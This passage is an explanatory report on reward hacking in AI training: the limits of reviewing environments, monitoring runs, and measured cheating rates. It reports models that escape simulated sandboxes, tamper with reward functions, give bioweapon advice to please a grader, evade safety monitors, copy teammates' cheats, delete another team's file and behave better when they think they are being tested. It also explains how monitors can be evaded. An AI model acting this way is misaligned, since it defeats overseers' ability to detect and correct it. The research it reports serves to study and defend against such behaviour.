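On the most varied benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3, the better reader identified the kind of exploit in most cases but the exact channel in less than half. A single reading identified the channel 29 percent of the time on average, so repeated readings helped even though the same model did all of them. These figures cover only exploits that agents had used, almost all of them visible in the files, so they exclude real flaws that no agent had exploited yet.

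Claude Opus 5 did the reading for both systems, and models did it in both versions of the hacker-fixer loop. The main human contribution in these experiments was the set of eight Terminal-Bench exploits. No experiment had people review the same environments that blind models attacked and then compared their findings.

People would probably also benefit from seeing the code, because it gives them information that a blind attacker lacks, but they may not benefit as much. The hackers in the loop could test an idea immediately, learn from its failure and return for another round, none of which a person can do in static review. The 2 percent on KernelBench therefore reflects reading combined with repeated attacks, and a person who only read the code would probably have left more exploits open.

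Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacking model of the same generation as the policy is unlikely to miss what the policy would find, because similar training leads both to similar exploits. That is a reason to use such a model to predict what a particular policy will do, but the two may also miss the same exploits until training changes the policy. A human reviewer is more likely to think of something different, as the eight exploits suggest, though for the same reason she may spend time on exploits that no policy would try.

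## How complete review has to be

Reading and search each miss some exploits, and a developer who uses both can't be sure of finding them all. How thorough review must be therefore depends on what a missed exploit does to the model and whether someone notices it in time. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how much damage exploits do. In one, a model trained on exploitable environments went on to attack simulated computer systems, while in the other, training on leaky tests made almost no difference.

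### Training on eighty flawed environments

Anthropic wanted to see what training would produce without its usual protections. It collected 80 of its own environments that a model had exploited in a real training run or that a quality review had found hackable. It then trained a large model, in its Claude Opus class, on all of them.

Anthropic tested the trained model in simulated scenarios, some of them based on the summer's security incidents. Another language model made up the response to every command, so nothing real was at risk. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems, including some that belonged to outsiders. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. In the cybersecurity simulations,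 neither the same model before this training nor any of the several public Anthropic models tested misbehaved to the same degree.

The comparison with the earlier version shows that the extra training changed the model, but not whether the change came from the flaws or from more practice at earning high scores. Comparison with the public models suggests the flaws are the more likely cause, because those models also had a lot of reinforcement learning, but in environments that Anthropic had tried to keep free of exploits.

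The experiment also used an unusually high proportion of hackable environments. All 80 could be exploited, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its production environments during its April freeze, and not all of those for exploits. The experiment doesn't show what a few missed exploits would do in an otherwise sound collection. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws contributed to its own models' incidents, but it doesn't think they were the only cause. It also found that training environments meant to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking, so the damage from missed exploits depends partly on what else the model learns.

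Finally, people or monitors had already found the flaws in all 80 environments, so the experiment most directly measures the harm from leaving known exploits unfixed. An exploit that escapes both review and monitoring may be rarer, in which case training reinforces it less often, or it may just be better hidden.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used a preregistered experiment to study a milder flaw, recording the main hypotheses and planned analyses before the data existed. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. In one arm, a program earned reward if it passed the problem's original tests, about three per problem. In the other arm, it had to pass a different set of about 105 automatically generated tests. The arms were otherwise the same, and each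 had five training runs of 400 steps.

On new problems, the models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had chosen in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The scoring slightly favoured the models trained with the stronger tests, because it used tests of the same kind. The gap also stayed within the 1.5-point margin for two other small models.

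The leak did, however, inflate the reward by 8.37 percentage points. In the Qwen runs, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, and confirmed that about 48 percent were wrong.

Training didn't make these wrong programs more common. Their share of the rewarded programs was already at its long-run level in the first steps and stayed there, and the untrained models wrote the same wrong answers. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none showed signs of deliberate cheating. This variety probably explains much of the result, because unrelated bugs give training little in common to reinforce. Replacing a clock, by contrast, is one trick that works on every kernel task, so each success makes the same behaviour more likely.

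### Why the two results are compatible

The policies in Anthropic's environments earned reward by cheating, while most of the wrong programs in Zhang's read like honest attempts that happened to pass. If wider misconduct starts with a model learning that cheating earns reward, ordinary bugs don't teach it that lesson. Zhang makes the same point and says the experiment doesn't test this mechanism. The models also differed greatly in ability. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to carry out a long attack on a company's network whatever it has learned, and EleutherAI found that even somewhat larger Qwen models were slow to start hacking.

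Zhang measured how often models solved new problems, while Anthropic measured how they behaved when cheating was possible. A developer who looks only at held-out scores could miss worsening behaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned to exploit flaws while their scores on standard tasks held steady or improved. The learned strategies carried over to other settings to a limited extent, and fine-tuning could transfer them from a capable model to others.

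A reviewer who can't fix everything should consider what the policy would learn from exploiting each flaw. Tests that miss an off-by-one error may be tolerable for a while. A score file that the policy can write to is much more dangerous, even if few attempts use it. The distinction isn't always clear, because the same weak tests can pass both patches with honest mistakes and patches written to detect the test inputs, like those in Rajan's audits. Whether weak tests are harmless depends on which kind of patch the policy tends to write.

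Zhang also offers a way to find the weak tests before training. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the audit counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. Across problems, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the reward that training later gave to wrong programs. The count can therefore predict where wrong programs will be rewarded, but not what harm that will do. The method also requires a stronger set of tests, and a developer who has one can usually train on it directly.

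### Watching the training run

Monitoring is the second line of defence. As training produces attempts, programs or other models scan them for signs of cheating, and people investigate the ones they flag. Unlike review, monitoring doesn't require anyone to imagine what the policy might do. Monitoring also lets developers undo some of the damage, as when Anthropic discarded three days of training.

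The simplest signal of reward hacking is a suspiciously high score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how the evaluation group used this signal on research-engineering tasks, then read every run in the three task families where it had found hacks. It found far more cases by reading every run, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't raised the score. The signal couldn't identify cheating on tasks with a maximum score of 1, which an honest solution also earns, so METR had a model read those transcripts. Both the score signal and the model's reading produced a very high rate of false alarms.

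False alarms are hard to avoid when cheating is rare. Suppose a training step has 25,000 attempts, about as many as Xiaomi reported, and 2 percent of them contain an exploit. A monitor that catches 90 percent of exploits and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts would raise 450 correct flags and 1,225 false ones. If only one attempt in 10,000 contains an exploit, the same monitor would raise two or three correct flags among about 1,250. People can't read that many transcripts at every step, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the true ones, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did.

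Developers need to catch only one use of an exploit to find the flawed environment. If a monitor has an even chance of recognizing each use, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about one in a thousand. But this assumes that the misses are independent. A monitor that doesn't recognize an exploit as cheating will miss the tenth use for the same reason as the first. Monitoring therefore helps more when a reviewer lacks the time to find an exploit than when both she and the monitor would fail to recognize it.

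Many monitors read the model's written reasoning, where a policy often states openly that it is taking a shortcut. Training could destroy this evidence. If it penalizes attempts that mention a shortcut, attempts that take the shortcut without mentioning it still earn full reward and become more common. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts might mistake their decline for progress. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's reasoning for this reason, but in spring 2026 it found that misconfigured environments had caused a fraction of its runs to do so.

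A policy could learn to evade any monitor whose verdict affects the reward, including one that reads only actions. Developers can avoid this by leaving the verdict out of the reward and using it to find and repair flawed environments. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect escape attempts. It had to modify the version used in training so that the model would not be rewarded for evading the classifier.

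Catching a cheat also does less good when other agents can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on teams of agents built from six frontier models. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when the shared record labelled it as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34 percent still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record. These agents learned from what they read and not from training, but environments in which agents share messages are now common. One missed exploit can then reach many agents that would not have found it themselves,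 so a monitor should remove the cheat from the shared record as well as reject it.

Banks have long combined review with monitoring. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the models that banks use for tasks such as estimating credit losses. It described three parts of validation: assessing whether a model's design is sound, monitoring the model while it is in use, and comparing its outputs with what actually happened. The regulators didn't expect the design assessment to find every fault. Reviewers of training environments don't regularly do the equivalent of the third part, which would be to compare their written predictions with the exploits that training found. The analogy is limited because a credit model doesn't search for weaknesses in the bank's checks, whereas a policy in training may find weaknesses in the checks on it and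 be reinforced for exploiting them.

### Models that cheat less

Review could also be less complete if models were less inclined to use the exploits it missed. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do seem less inclined to cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds rates of 4.1 percent each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 14.1 percent for the older Claude Opus 5. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

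The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, so the estimates are rough. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file another team was using, which is reckless but isn't an attack on a verifier. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

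Even the lowest of these rates would matter in training. If a policy cheated in 0.8 percent of attempts at an impossible task, about one in eight groups of 16 attempts would contain a cheat, which training would then reinforce. At 4.1 percent, about half the groups would. With a lower rate, an exploit takes hold later and monitors have more time to notice it, but training still reinforces the exploit once it appears. The published rates describe finished models, and a model partway through training may behave quite differently.

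A developer can try to lower the rate further by telling the model not to cheat, but nobody can write a warning about an exploit that nobody has foreseen. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested whether a general warning works. The researchers added a folder named `admin` to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The folder contained the reference solution and the tests, along with a note explaining what the files were. Software recorded every access to the planted files, so no one had to judge whether an agent had cheated. Five models attempted the tasks with no warning or with one of four warnings, each more specific than the last.

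| Model | No warning | "May include hacking vulnerability" | "May contain an information leak" | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

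The vaguest warning is the closest to what a developer could write about an unforeseen exploit. It roughly halved cheating for four of the models, from 33 to 18 percent overall, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often with it than without it. Mentioning an information leak reduced the four models' cheating much more, and a developer can write such a warning knowing only the class of flaw. A reviewer's list of flaw classes is therefore useful for writing instructions as well as for repairing code.

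Some of the recorded cheating was fairly innocent. In one task, Claude Opus 5, which had been given no warning, read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Other cases were less innocent, such as when GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of `admin` and reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the scripts there. The planted files were easy to find and plainly labelled, so the results may not apply to exploits that a model has to build. Roth and colleagues count only access to these files, so their rates are a lower bound on cheating of all kinds.

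Warnings carry a further risk during training, which was not part of this experiment. If a policy ignores a warning, cheats and earns the reward, the update reinforces ignoring the warning along with the cheat. Inaccurate statements about the environment can also do harm. Models that had been told "You do not have internet access" encountered the real internet and may have kept believing that it was simulated. Anthropic then told its evaluation partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead.

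Low cheating rates are also less reassuring if models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude models in an environment with a planted shortcut and compared two prompts. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts with one prompt, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls these results, which come from a single environment, very tentative.

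Anthropic's measurements make the concern more plausible. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts (32 percent for Opus 5) the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can use these figures to correct a measured cheating rate.

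A low rate could also have several causes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a game and learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. A model that avoids the shortcuts that tests usually contain might similarly have learned to recognize those shortcuts rather than to do the task as intended. Fable 5.2 fits this suspicion in one respect. On peralice's wider set of planted shortcuts, it cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. Peralice then gave it an ordinary Terminal-Bench task whose grader had real flaws, and raised the target score so that the model couldn't succeed easily. The model moved work outside the part of the program that the grader measured and tuned its solution to the evaluation data.
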